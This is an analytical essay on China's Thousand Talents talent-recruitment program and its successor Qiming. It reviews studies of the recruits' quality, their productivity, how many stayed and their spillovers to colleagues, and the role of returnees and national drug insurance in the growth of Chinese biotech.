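The program's success with entrepreneurs is probably smaller than it sounds. A 2016 application notice, *2016年国家“千人计划”申报工作的通知*, let entrepreneurs apply if they had been back in China for no more than six years and had founded a company two to five years earlier, so applicants had already returned. If earlier rounds had similar rules, the program mostly gave awards to founders whom the Chinese economy had already attracted. The awards may have helped their companies, and the prospect of one may have tempted others to return. But the number of entrepreneurs in the program is a poor measure of how many it recruited.

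The evidence on academics is better. Zweig, Kang and Wang collected the CVs of 733 of the 1,723 scientists and academics who had won Thousand Talents awards by 2013, and of 248 recruits to the older Changjiang program. They compared the recruits' h-indexes (a scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Among people of the same age, sex and field, part-time Thousand Talents recruits had an h-index about 80 percent higher than full-time Changjiang scholars, while full-time Thousand Talents recruits did no better than those scholars. The results were similar for the number of papers and the standing of the journals.

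So the Thousand Talents program, with a million-yuan bonus and the Party's backing, attracted no better full-time academics than the Ministry of Education's older program, which paid an extra 200,000 yuan a year. Li had started Thousand Talents because the ministry couldn't bring back the best, so it seems to have failed at its own goal.

Moving to China may explain part of the gap between part-time and full-time recruits. Zweig and colleagues point out that someone who keeps a post abroad keeps a stronger network there and avoids much of the administrative work in China. But Thousand Talents recruits had been in the program for five years at most, and an h-index builds up over a whole career, so most of the gap probably existed before they joined.

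Zweig and his coauthors nevertheless defend the part-time track because it gave China some access to excellent scientists who would never have moved there. How much access is unclear. The minimum for a part-time recruit was six months in China over three years. Lee Wei Ling's doubts about paying Alan Colman to spend a quarter of his time in Singapore apply even more to someone who spends a sixth of the year in China.

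### Resistance at home

Some senior scientists stayed abroad for reasons that a bonus couldn't remove. In a 2004 web survey of 3,000 people that Zweig and his coauthors cite, the strongest deterrent to returning was complicated human relations in China. In science, these relations mattered mostly for grants. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had joined Thousand Talents in 2011, told them that relationships determined 30 to 40 percent of a proposal's evaluation, and that a newcomer needed at least three years to earn people's trust. In a 2011 survey for the Organization Department, recruits also complained of having to share their award money with local colleagues.

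Two of the three authors attended a small meeting with Li in Shenzhen in 2012, where the president of a university in Dalian complained that the returnees' large salaries and privileges were discouraging his locally trained staff. When Li pressed him, he admitted that a third of his faculty had degrees from his own university. He was protecting his own people, but his complaint had some merit. Rao had also argued that scientists who built their careers in China should be able to compete for the same support.

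The president had been a visiting scholar in the United States but had no foreign doctorate. To test whether that affected recruitment, the study followed 27 universities and their 61 presidents from 1999 to 2012 and counted the recruits each university attracted through Thousand Talents and the Changjiang program. It compared each university with itself under different presidents, so the lasting prestige of a place like Peking University does not explain the results.

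A university attracted about 80 percent more recruits under a president with a foreign doctorate than under one who had never studied abroad. The study reports this as 1.79 additional recruits, but the calculation is in logarithms, so 1.79 is a ratio. Time abroad as a visiting scholar made no clear difference. Universities attracted about 37 percent fewer recruits under presidents promoted from within, and about 60 percent more after reforms such as a separate hiring system or part-time deans from abroad.

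These figures don't prove that the presidents caused the change. The government may have sent foreign-trained outsiders to universities it had already decided to reform. Even so, the pattern fits what recruits said, and suggests that the same award helped a recruit more if the university was ready to make use of them.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences was harder to change. Its senior researchers chose new group leaders, and in 2013 only 27 percent of its institute directors had foreign doctorates. Thousand Talents recruits at the academy had an h-index about a quarter lower than those at universities. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist, objected that the academy's scientists worked on national projects such as space travel and cared less about papers. Zweig replied that two returnees at one of the academy's physics institutes described publications as the main basis for promotion, but this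 is weak evidence.

### Which young scientists accepted

The most careful study of the youth branch is the one that Shi, Liu and Wang published in *Science* in 2023. They started with 721 winners from the first four rounds, in 2011 to 2013, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s return incentive scheme lures young scientists*. From these they drew 73 people who had turned the award down and 339 who had earned doctorates abroad, accepted, and then worked in China for at least five years. (SCCEI gives the second number as 399, but several news reports agree on 339, which is more likely to be right.)

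The scientists who accepted offers were good, but those who declined were better. More than half of those who accepted had doctorates from the world's top 100 programs. They had published 2.39 papers a year before returning, which put them in the top 15 percent of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. Those who declined had published 2.93 papers a year, which put them in the top 10 percent.

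Scientists who accepted the award and those who declined it differed far more in their jobs than in their publications. Of those who declined, 89 percent had faculty posts abroad, compared with 14 percent of those who accepted. The decliners' research grants averaged $30,365 a year, compared with $4,439 for those who accepted. Most of the scientists who accepted were postdocs or research fellows in other people's laboratories, and the award offered them the kind of position and funding the decliners already had. Wang told Inside Higher Ed that the program appealed much less to researchers who could already run their own projects abroad.

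The 73 scientists who declined are a small group, and it probably leaves out many of the strongest Chinese scientists abroad. Every winner had agreed in principle with a Chinese university to apply, so even those who declined had been at least somewhat interested in moving. Most Chinese scientists who were happy at universities like Stanford never applied. The gap between 2.39 and 2.93 therefore probably understates how far the recruits fell short of the best Chinese scientists abroad.

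### What the recruits produced

The University of Hong Kong, where Wang works, says the study matched each recruit with someone abroad who had earned a doctorate in the same field at the same institution at about the same time, and whose early publications and citations were very similar (HKU 2023).

After returning, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than these peers and kept their lead in high-impact journals. They published slightly fewer papers as first author, in most laboratory sciences the person who did the main experiments, but 2.4 times as many as last author, usually the head of the group. China had made postdocs laboratory heads earlier than American or European universities would have.

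When the study held funding and team size constant, the ratio for last-author papers fell from 2.4 to 1.4. A matched scientist abroad who publishes one last-author paper a year would therefore be expected to publish about 1.7 (2.4 divided by 1.4) with the recruit's grants and staff, compared with the recruit's 2.4. By this reckoning, money and staff account for at least half of the recruits' advantage. For papers of all kinds, the adjustment removes almost all of the advantage, and in the study's words, recruits "barely outperformed" their peers.

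The results by field are consistent with this. Recruits gained most in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, where research needs equipment and many people. In mathematics and theoretical physics they gained nothing over their peers, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*. Extra students let a biologist run more experiments at once, but they do less to help a theorist come up with ideas.

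Better scientists attract larger grants and more students, however, so some of the effect that the adjustment attributes to money is probably due to talent. The program could still have helped recruits in ways beyond salary, because they had lacked grants and students. Wang reads the finding as a criticism of how the United States and Europe fund young scientists. Anyone hoping to repeat the result should budget for laboratories and research staff as well as salaries.

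The sample includes only recruits who had spent at least five years in China, which may make the program look better than it was. It would exclude someone who came back, found the politics unbearable and left after two years, and such people had probably published less while there.

Ash and his coauthors found less favorable results. Recruits' output fell for the first three years after the award, presumably while they were setting up laboratories, then rose to about 13.5 percent above that of comparable scientists in years four to six. Over the full six years, the gains and losses canceled out. Their paper is a preliminary draft, but it covers a broader group of recruits.

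Differences in method help explain the gap between the two results. The main estimates by Ash and colleagues include winners who never took up the award, which dilutes any effect. They also include people with Chinese doctorates, who gained less than those with foreign ones, whereas Shi and his coauthors studied only people with foreign doctorates. Ash and colleagues' comparison group consists of researchers with Chinese surnames and experience abroad, some of whom may have moved back to China without an award, so their comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of the award alone. Together, the studies suggest that the award made young experimental scientists with foreign doctorates noticeably more productive after a few years, and did less for other recipients.

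Both studies count papers but not patents, companies or drugs, so they measure only part of what the recruits produced. Ash and his coauthors also found that colleagues in the recruits' new departments began to publish more. For the recruits' own output, both studies concentrate on the rounds up to 2013. The 2017 round alone selected more people than all the rounds from 2011 to 2013 combined, and the later recruits may not have done as well.

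The youth branch cost less than 0.5 percent of China's academic research budget, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*, and Shi and his coauthors suggest expanding it.

### How many stayed

Nobody seems to have published the share of Thousand Talents recruits who stayed after their first contracts ended. That figure would settle much of the argument about the program.

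The closest official evidence on whether recruits stayed is a survey that the Organization Department commissioned in early 2011, *千人计划实施状况问卷调查综述* (2011). Of the scientists and other specialists recruited to existing institutions, 65 percent meant to stay in China for the long term, 30.2 percent were waiting to see how things went, and 4.8 percent planned to leave. They were answering the organization that had recruited them, and almost none had reached the end of a three-year contract. Only 83.2 percent had taken up their posts, and 67 percent had started work. The survey report advised officials to start thinking about where recruits would go when their contracts expired.

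Ash and his coauthors provide a rough clue to how many winners in the youth branch stayed. They counted winners as not having taken up the award if they held a post anywhere other than the institution that had recruited them. By this test, about 86 percent had taken it up. If the researchers used the jobs people held when they checked, around 2021, then at least that share were still at the same institution. That would include 134 of the 152 people selected in 2011, a remarkable retention rate after a decade. But they don't say which date they used, and they treat the other 14 percent as people who never came.

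Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Academic Environment on Turnover Intention*, offer some indirect support. In mid-2020 they asked 482 holders of national awards at 14 leading Chinese universities how likely they were to move to another university. The average answer was 2.35 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Many of them had never worked abroad, though, and the question was about changing universities, which usually means moving within China. Chinese universities competed hard for award holders, and the Ministry of Education told them in 2013 and again in 2017 to stop poaching from one another. A university that lost a recruit to a richer rival might reasonably have called the program a failure, even though the recruit was still in China.

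Most of the young recruits probably stayed, since they had given up their jobs abroad and China was offering them more independence than they had left behind. In the senior program, however, many members had never moved. The rules for its part-time track included a clause for people who had already joined full time but had failed "for special reasons" to keep their agreements. They could switch to the part-time track with the approval of their employer and the program's office. The clause doesn't include numbers, but officials would hardly have written it for one or two people. A head count of recruits in the early years therefore includes some who had promised to move and didn't.

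It is not known whether part-time recruits even worked their two months a year. The list of senior recruits was never public, and no audit of their time in China seems to have appeared. Ash and his coauthors left the senior program out of their study partly because they could not tell how much each recruit had taken part in it.

### Qiming

China stopped promoting Thousand Talents in 2018, as US investigators were looking into scientists who had taken part, but it kept recruiting. Reuters reported that the government quietly revived the initiative about two years later under a new name and format (Taipei Times, 2023), based on more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023 and interviews with three people with knowledge of the matter. The main replacement is a program called Qiming.

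Qiming typically pays a signing bonus of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), several times what Li's program offered, and helps recruits buy homes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees it, which suggests that China is now more interested in recruiting engineers for industries such as semiconductors than professors. That change makes sense if the aim is technology, since the earlier program's money did little to attract established academics.

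Recent recruitment is also much harder to study, because the government stopped publishing the names of successful applicants in 2019. Shi and Ash, each with coauthors, built their samples from the published lists of the youth branch, so researchers outside the Chinese government cannot easily repeat either comparison for the scientists and engineers China has recruited since.

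## What have returning scientists added to the work of others?

The economic case for paying recruits with public money depends on what other people gain, and Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou (2026) suggest that in China they have gained a lot. They analyzed more than 600,000 papers from 2003 to 2022 in the most selective journals in chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. The papers had over 1.2 million authors at about 65,000 institutions. SCCEI reports that local scientists did better work after publishing with a returnee. Even those who never did seemed to benefit from having returnees nearby.

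Ru and colleagues define a returnee as anyone with a Chinese name whose affiliation changes from a foreign institution to one in China. The yearly number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and the total was nearly 10,000, more than half of them from the United States. The count includes scientists with and without a government award, so the study can't measure the effect of any one program. It also leaves out people who never published in a top journal after moving, which probably makes the returnees look more successful than they were.

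Over the same period, the share of papers in these journals with at least one author based in China rose from about 4 percent to 27 percent. Returnees wrote some of those papers, but estimates of how many vary with the definition. *More Chinese scientists in America are going back home* (Ohio State University, 2019) reports that Cong Cao, Caroline Wagner and colleagues attributed 12 percent of China's papers to researchers who had worked abroad, a share Wagner thought was probably too low. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* (Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman, 2023) found that 38 percent of China's 2018 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics had at least one author who had returned from the United States. Neither figure measures how much returnees added to other scientists' work, because a paper counts even if the returnee did all the work on it.

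### Gains to coauthors

Ru and colleagues studied scientists who already had coauthors outside China, to separate the returnee's influence from that of foreign contacts in general. They scored each scientist on citations, adjusted for the number of coauthors. The score rose by about 8 percent in the year of the scientist's first paper with a returnee, and the gain was about 15 percent three years later.

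Foreign contacts alone probably don't explain that pattern, but other explanations are harder to rule out. Returnees setting up laboratories look for capable local partners and may choose chemists whose work is already improving, in which case some of the improvement would have come anyway. The joint paper may also account for part of the first-year gain, since a returnee's paper might attract citations regardless of its coauthors.

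Another problem with using citations to measure quality is home bias, the tendency of researchers to cite work from their own country. *Paper Tiger* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) studies this bias in citations to Chinese science. China's scientific community has grown so quickly that a scientist who becomes better known there can collect many more citations without gaining readers elsewhere.

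Sudden deaths provide a cleaner test, because nobody chooses when a collaboration will end that way. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. They followed the stars' coauthors on medical school faculties, a total of 5,267 star-coauthor pairs. The comparison group was coauthors of stars who had not died, chosen so that the coauthors' output had followed a similar path up to that point.

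After a star scientist died, the output of the star's coauthors fell by 5 to 8 percent, with papers in frequently cited journals counted more heavily, and it had not recovered by the end of the study. The drop was smaller but still clear when Azoulay and his colleagues left out papers written with the star. As a check, they assigned invented dates of death to the comparison group and found no drop.

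These losses are about as large as the gains in China, which makes the Chinese result more believable. They probably understate how much the coauthors had benefited from working with the stars, since people don't forget a technique when the person who taught it dies. But the stars were in roughly the top 5 percent of American life scientists, and most returnees are not that eminent.

### Gains to colleagues

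The most surprising claim by Ru and colleagues is that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17 percent in the quality of work by local scientists who had never published with a returnee or a foreign coauthor. That rate can't apply to every new arrival, because ten arrivals would then raise quality nearly fivefold. The relationship was weaker across all local scientists, including those who worked directly with returnees.

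Part of the 17 percent probably reflects where returnees choose to work. A scientist with several offers will prefer a university that is improving, and a university with a growing budget can hire returnees and good local scientists at the same time. Ru and colleagues accounted for how strong each institution already was, but that doesn't fully solve the problem, because two universities can be equally good in 2012 while only one is improving.

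Ash and his coauthors, who studied the youth branch of Thousand Talents, handled this better. They compared scientists in 751 departments that had received a recruit with scientists in other departments of the same university and in the same field elsewhere, so a boom across a whole university or field would affect both groups. In their 2022 draft, they estimated that each colleague published about 0.1 more papers a year after the first recruit arrived, a gain of roughly 2 percent. Citations did not clearly rise, and the share of papers in the top tenth of journals fell slightly.

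Even this small gain is uncertain. In December 2021, seven months before that draft, Ash and his coauthors had reported that output among colleagues fell by around 2 percent. By 2024, they reported a gain of 5 to 10 percent in the number of papers, which they still called modest. None of their estimates is close to 17 percent. The two studies measure different things, since Ru and colleagues looked at citations to papers in elite journals and Ash and his coauthors mostly at papers of every kind. But the gap is so wide that 17 percent is best treated as a ceiling.

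A small effect per person can still matter across a department. By the 2024 estimate, a department had about 40 scientists, so 0.1 more papers a year from each would come to 4, about as many as the average recruit published a year before joining the program. But many departments received several recruits, so the gain from each recruit was smaller.

Research outside China also suggests that having a famous colleague does little for most scientists. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities, a natural experiment because the colleagues who remained had no say in who left. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) reports that Waldinger's 2012 paper found no sign that losing distinguished scientists harmed their former colleagues' work. Azoulay et al. similarly found that coauthors at the star's own institution lost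 no more than those elsewhere.

Waldinger's result may differ from the losses after sudden deaths because scientists in the 1930s worked in teams much less than they do now. Another possible reason is that Waldinger looked at people who shared a department, many of whom had probably never worked with the person they lost.

### Better people join later

Agrawal and his coauthors studied what happened when departments gained star scientists rather than lost them. They followed 140 evolutionary biology departments from 1980 to 2008 and defined a star as someone in the top tenth for citation-weighted papers. After a star joined a department, its other scientists produced about 46 percent more citation-weighted papers per person.

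On average, the output of scientists already in the department did not clearly rise. It roughly doubled, from a low base, for the 9 percent or so who had already cited the star's work. Output may have fallen among colleagues who worked on other topics, perhaps because money and posts went to the star's field, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

Most of the department's improvement came from later hires. The average quality of new hires, judged by their earlier papers, rose by 64 percent, starting a year after the star arrived. Departments outside the top 25 gained much more than the leading ones, where a star's name does less to attract recruits.

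Stars may choose departments that are already improving, but Agrawal and his coauthors found no improvement in the years before a star arrived. They also looked at developmental biology departments in the same universities, which should have improved too if a large donation or an ambitious president had helped the whole university. Those departments didn't clearly improve. Agrawal and his coauthors are still cautious about calling their results causal.

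Waldinger's later work on Germany (2016) supports the same explanation. Departments that lost stars did decline a great deal, because they could no longer attract other successful scientists. Ash and his coauthors cite similar evidence from China, where Ning Jia and Belton Fleisher found that mathematics departments joined by a young Thousand Talents recruit could later hire better people. Ash's team itself reported in 2024 that people who joined a department after a recruit were 5 to 15 percent more productive than otherwise expected.

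Better hiring may also explain some of the 17 percent. If a university hires better scientists after its first returnees arrive, the average quality of its local staff will rise even if nobody there has learned anything new.

When a star scientist attracts other hires, the country gains much less than the university does. In the American data, the typical new arrival had been publishing for almost ten years and had probably come from another university, which lost what the star's department gained. Agrawal and his coauthors concluded that moving stars around mostly redistributes talent. China can come out ahead if the later hires return from abroad, but moving a good chemist from Lanzhou to Shanghai doesn't improve Chinese chemistry. Ash and colleagues suspect that much of the Chinese effect was redistribution, because the good departments were getting bigger and their advantage disappeared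 once the figures were normalized.

### The life sciences

Ru and colleagues found that the gains to local scientists were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and were weaker or absent in the life sciences, the field most relevant to biotechnology. Returning life scientists also fell behind similarly qualified peers who had stayed in the United States, while returning chemists pulled ahead of theirs. Yet in their study of young recruits, Shi, Liu and Wang found that the life sciences were among the fields in which recruits gained most.

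The studies followed different people, which explains much of the conflict. Shi and his coauthors studied young award winners, most of whom had never run a laboratory. Ru and colleagues included scientists of any age who moved at any point in two decades, some without a special grant. A postdoc who took the award gained a laboratory, but a professor who left a good one in Boston had to build another in Beijing.

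The studies also measured different things, so they could both be right about the same scientist. Shi and his coauthors mainly counted papers, while Ru and colleagues counted citations to papers in a small set of elite journals. A biologist who would have published two papers a year in the United States, with 100 citations each, might instead publish three in China with 50 each. Her output would be half again as high, but her total citations would be a quarter lower.

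The evidence supports the claim that young life scientists who won the award published more papers than similar scientists abroad, but not the broader claim that moving to China made life scientists more influential. The lack of evidence for greater influence probably matters more for biotechnology, because a drug industry may depend more on a few important discoveries than on the number of papers.

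Citations may still slightly understate the quality of returnees' work. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education (*Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, 2026) that some returnees lose international collaborators. A scientist who no longer visits American laboratories or speaks at American conferences may be cited less for experiments that are just as good. The average also covers the years since 2003, and conditions for biologists in China have changed a great deal since then.

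Why local life scientists benefited so little is unclear. Ru and colleagues suggest that some research environments were better able to use what returnees brought, but did not test this. A lack of spillovers in biology can't be the reason, since the coauthors who suffered when a star died were life scientists.

### Scientists who stay abroad

China also gains from scientists who never return. Xie and Freeman (2020), in *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, used names to identify researchers born in China who were working elsewhere. Their papers received about twice as many citations as other papers of the same age. The researchers were also unusually likely to write papers with scientists in China and to cite Chinese work, and scientists in China were more likely to cite theirs. Xie and Freeman argue that these links helped China to catch up between 2000 and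 2015.

Counting coauthored papers also misses many of the connections between the United States and China. Xie and Freeman estimated in 2023 that Chinese-born researchers in the United States had contributed to 27 percent of American papers in the fields studied. These papers far outnumbered those with both an American and a Chinese address, and many of their authors had trained beside people who by then ran laboratories in China.

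An earlier study, Tian's (2016) *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress*, also found that Chinese scientists in China benefited from international collaboration, particularly with overseas Chinese. It combined publication records with survey answers from 451 Chinese scientists at leading universities in China and abroad. Over 2,400 people had received the survey, and those with more international contacts may have been more likely to answer.

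Hannas, Chang and Chou, in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, argue that a scientist's return may not be in China's interest. A professor who stays at a leading American university keeps access to its students, equipment and unpublished ideas, and can still work with people in China. This is similar to the argument for part-time appointments, and it is a serious objection to spending heavily on permanent moves, especially for senior scientists.

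But a contact abroad doesn't seem to fully replace a returnee. The scientists in the coauthor study by Ru and colleagues already had foreign collaborators, and their work still improved after they began publishing with a returnee. Someone who is there every week can look at a failed experiment and suggest what to try next, which is much harder from another continent.

US–China tensions will also mean fewer ethnically Chinese professors abroad in the future, because fewer students are going there to train. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Building a Wall Around Science* that these tensions made ethnically Chinese students 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs. China may depend less on professors abroad by then, because most of its leading researchers have spent their whole careers in China, as Udesky (2026) reports in *The number of China's elite scientists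 who have been trained abroad is falling*.

### What recruits pass on, and how quickly

Recruits appear to help their colleagues more through knowledge than through money or connections. Ash and his coauthors found that recruits with foreign doctorates raised each colleague's output by about 0.15 papers a year, while those with Chinese doctorates had almost no effect. Both groups had the same title and similar grants, so money and prestige cannot easily explain the difference. Recruits with foreign doctorates may have been better scientists, but in that case their colleagues still gained from their ability.

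The study of sudden deaths is consistent with this. Coauthors lost more output when the star's work had been widely cited, but not when the star had been especially good at winning grants. Those who worked on the topics most similar to the star's lost about 12 percent of their output. Output did not fall for coauthors who had appeared only in the middle of the author list, where life scientists usually put minor contributors.

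Much of this knowledge is tacit. Lee, who worried about what the United States loses when a Chinese scientist leaves, gave the example of knowing which research questions are worth asking. Papers rarely explain why a scientist dropped other projects, and a young scientist may learn more from those reasons than from the published result.

Coauthors and colleagues who work on closely related problems therefore probably benefit most. Students and postdocs probably gain too, but there is less evidence about them. Azoulay and his coauthors studied faculty members, and most students never publish in the elite journals that Ru and colleagues searched. Ash and his coauthors did find that, about two years after arriving, recruits began to publish more with people in their first year of research, which suggests that the recruits were training new scientists.

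Coauthors seem to benefit within a year and gain more over the next two. The effect on hiring is also quick, at least in the American departments. Recruits usually need about three years to get a new laboratory working well, so many colleagues will wait longer for a first joint paper. Students take the longest. In Singapore, even Ng Huck Hui, who arrived as a trained scientist, worked at Edison Liu's institute for about eight years before succeeding him, far longer than a three-year contract.

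## How much of China's biotech industry came from returnees?

Returnees founded or led most of China's top biotech companies, and without them the industry would probably have grown later and more slowly. But the best-known founders mostly came home without help from a recruitment program. The industry boomed after 2016 largely because China's national health insurance began paying for new drugs.

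### A seller of new drugs

A decade ago Chinese drug companies mostly made generics, copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Georgetown University's *Over the Past Decade, Early-Stage Drug Innovation Shifted Toward China* (2026) counts early-stage drug programs around the world, treating each use of a drug against a particular disease as one program. Chinese companies originated 829 of these programs in 2015 and 6,145 in 2024. Their share of the world total rose from 8 to 32 percent, while the American share fell from 48 to 37 percent.

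A drug that a company tries against five cancers counts five times in those figures, so counting molecules is safer. In *Beyond Efficiency*, a Boston Consulting Group study, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 44 percent of the new molecules entering human trials in 2025 came from China and 27 percent from the United States. The two countries were about level in 2020. But few of the Chinese molecules in 2025 were wholly original, with only 11 aimed at a biological target that nobody had tried before.

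Western companies get access to these drugs mainly through out-licensing deals, in which a Chinese company sells the right to develop and market a drug abroad. *China's innovative drugs* (Zhu, 2026) reports 157 such deals in 2025 with a disclosed value of about $136 billion, up from 94 deals and $52 billion in 2024. The total for 2026 had passed $120 billion by mid-September (People's Daily, *中国イノベーティブ医薬品の海外進出加速 海外ライセンス契約総額1200億ドル超*, 2026). A month later, Roche agreed to a deal worth up to $15 billion with the Chinese drugmaker Hansoh (Waldron, *Roche returns to China’s ADC powerhouse Hansoh for $15B biobucks pact*, 2026). Deals to bring foreign drugs into China will total only a little over $2 billion this year, according to an estimate in Yicai Global's *Chinese Drugmakers' Potential In-Licensing Deals to Likely Double* (2026).

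Chinese companies have received far less money than these totals. Novartis licensed a treatment from Abogen in October 2026 in a deal with a headline value of $7.8 billion, but it will pay only $575 million upfront, according to Ya Libnan's *Big Pharma's China deals worth billions* (2026). The rest depends on the drug reaching milestones, and most early-stage drugs fail. Wu and colleagues estimate that upfront licensing payments and stock market listings together brought Chinese biotech companies about $40 billion in the five years to 2025. That is less than a third of the headline value of licensing deals in 2025 alone.

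China is also still mostly a hub for early-stage work, and its companies usually rely on large Western ones to bring successful drugs to market (Axios, *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo*, 2026). Exceptions include BeOne, which sells its own drugs around the world.

### Four founders

Zhongru Gan moved back to China in 1995 and later founded Gan & Lee, which makes insulin. He had spent eight years as a senior researcher at Merck in the United States and started a small company there in 1994, according to Citeline's *Journey East*. The best-known recruitment program of the time, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was for academic scientists and had little to offer someone starting a company.

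Samantha Du learned the drug business at Pfizer in the United States, where her work included licensing, and returned to China in 2001. Zai Lab, which she founded in 2014, made good use of that experience by starting with the Chinese rights to Western drugs, but the business is still modest. Analysts expect one new cancer drug to reach peak sales of about $500 million a year, more than Zai Lab's whole China business brought in during 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Zai Lab offers reality check on China’s biotech ascent*. The company has an advantage in testing because its few hundred trial specialists in China can move a drug through early trials without an outside contractor.

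Michael Yu returned to China in 2006, two years before Thousand Talents began, after working at biotech companies in California. He founded Innovent in 2011. Chinese regulators approved its weight-loss drug mazdutide in June 2025, and CKGSB's *From copycats to cutting edge* (2025) describes it as the first in the world to act on both the GLP-1 and glucagon receptors. Innovent had licensed the molecule from Eli Lilly, so this was a success in development more than in discovery. In October 2025, the Japanese company Takeda agreed to a deal worth up to $11.4 billion for Innovent's own cancer drugs, BioWorld reported.

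Xiaodong Wang received the most help from the state. He was a biochemist at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, with long-term funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity. In 2003 he agreed to help lead the National Institute of Biological Sciences, a new government-funded institute in Beijing, while keeping his Texas post. In 2010 he moved to China for good and co-founded BeiGene, now called BeOne, with the American entrepreneur John Oyler. According to the Hong Kong financial news service Finet, BeOne had revenue of $5.34 billion in 2025 and made its first annual profit, $287 million. Most of the revenue came from Brukinsa, a blood cancer drug that US regulators approved in 2019.

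The government recruited Wang to run a research institute, starting with a part-time appointment, and BeOne came later. Wang brought scientific judgment and a reputation that helped with hiring. Oyler, who had already built and sold a contract research company in Beijing, knew the commercial side. He wasn't a returnee, and BeOne's success owes a good deal to him.

In an interview for Yang Report's *What Propels China's Bio Innovation?*, Wang attributed China's rise in biotech to how difficult the United States is for Chinese scientists past a certain age. Most of the young academics who accepted Chinese awards had no faculty post abroad, which fits his explanation.

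### Who runs the leading companies

Wu and colleagues studied 306 founders, chief executives, research heads and medical chiefs at about 90 leading companies and found that about 63 percent were returnees. The share was 61 percent at companies founded by 2015, 68 percent at those founded from 2016 to 2021, and 49 percent at newer ones. The newest group includes only 41 people, so the recent drop is uncertain.

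Returnees ran a large majority of the successful companies that Wu and colleagues studied, though they make up a tiny share of Chinese graduates. But the study chose companies by market value or funding raised, which left out those that failed, so its figures don't show that returnees were more likely to succeed. Investors may simply have preferred founders with American doctorates.

Home-grown companies have also done well. Hengrui, an old generics maker that turned to new drugs, made a profit of 7.7 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) in 2025, nearly four times BeOne's. Hansoh's founder, Zhong Huijuan, was a chemistry teacher in China before she went into the drug business. Both companies could pay for research with their profits from generics, while most returnees needed investors.

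Leaders of Chinese biotech companies typically had a different background from Thousand Talents recruits, who were mostly professors. *Redefining the Scholar-Athlete* (2020), a study by the recruiting firm Russell Reynolds Associates, looked at more than 55 chief executives of leading Chinese biotech companies. Forty-two percent had worked for a large drug company and 66 percent for another biotech, but only 26 percent had worked in academia. A company that wants American approval for a drug needs someone with experience of American regulators, which few professors have.

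Many of these people found their way home through private contacts. In 2001 two friends from Wuhan, who had met as graduate students in California, got a dozen Chinese expatriates together in San Jose to trade advice on drug development. Fifteen years later many members of the group had returned to start businesses, according to Qiming's *'Sea Turtles' Give China's Drug Startups a Shot in the Arm* (2016), an article that Bloomberg first published. ("Sea turtle" is Chinese slang for a returnee.)

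### Why the boom began when it did

Experienced returnees could do little without money or a market. Adam Zhao, who had worked for large drug companies in the United States, went back to China in 2003 hoping to start a company that would develop new drugs. Investors weren't interested, he told Russell Reynolds Associates, so he set up a business distributing medical devices.

Several things changed in the following 15 years, and *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) has done the most to separate their effects. Barwick, Xia and Xia found that the number of clinical trials in China began to pull away from the American trend in 2016–17, after years of not doing so, when the government began negotiating the prices of new medicines with drug companies. A company that accepted a price cut, typically 50 to 60 percent, got its drug onto the national insurance list, which covers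 over 95 percent of the population.

Companies gained from the bargain because sales volumes rose by 350 percent on average. For example, a company that had sold 100 packs at 1,000 yuan each would sell 450 packs at 450 yuan after a 55 percent price cut, and its revenue would rise from 100,000 to about 200,000 yuan. For cancer drugs, revenue rose by 500 percent on average.

Barwick and colleagues tested whether insurance caused the growth in trials by comparing 332 disease categories. Trials increased most for diseases where the insurance list had added the most drugs, and did not increase after 2015 for diseases where it had added none. They then estimated how much each cause contributed to the growth in cancer trials between 2016 and 2024. The table adds four other common explanations that their estimates don't cover.

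| Explanation | When it changed | Share of growth in cancer trials |
|---|---|---|
| National insurance for new drugs | From 2016 | 43% |
| Returning talent and growth in Chinese research, combined | Gradually, without a jump in 2016 | 24% |
| Venture capital | Rising before 2016 | 19% |
| Faster permission for trials, with two other policies | From 2015 | Under 1% |
| Hong Kong's listing rule | 2018 | No estimate |
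| Cheap and fast trials | Long-standing | No estimate |
| Contract research firms | Gradually | No estimate |
| Large supply of Chinese graduates | Gradually | No estimate |

The 24 percent is probably too high as an estimate of what returnees added after 2016, because it includes the growth of research by scientists who never left. It is probably too low as a measure of how much the industry depended on returnees, because it covers what changed around 2016, and many returnees were already there. When the insurance market opened, domestic companies accounted for 88 percent of the increase in trials run by private companies, and returnees led many of those domestic companies. Without people who knew how to develop a drug, China might have spent much of its insurance money on foreign medicines. A calculation that divides growth into separate shares can't measure this kind of dependence.

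The approval reforms also probably mattered more than the table suggests. They cut the average wait for permission to start human trials from 501 days before 2015 to 87, according to ITIF's *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026). Barwick and colleagues estimate that the reform of trial applications raised the number of trials by about 8 percent, though they find almost no effect on the growth in cancer trials. The lack of growth in diseases without new insurance coverage is strong evidence that faster approval was not enough by itself. But a company that hoped to sell to insured patients gained a lot from starting its trials more than a year sooner.

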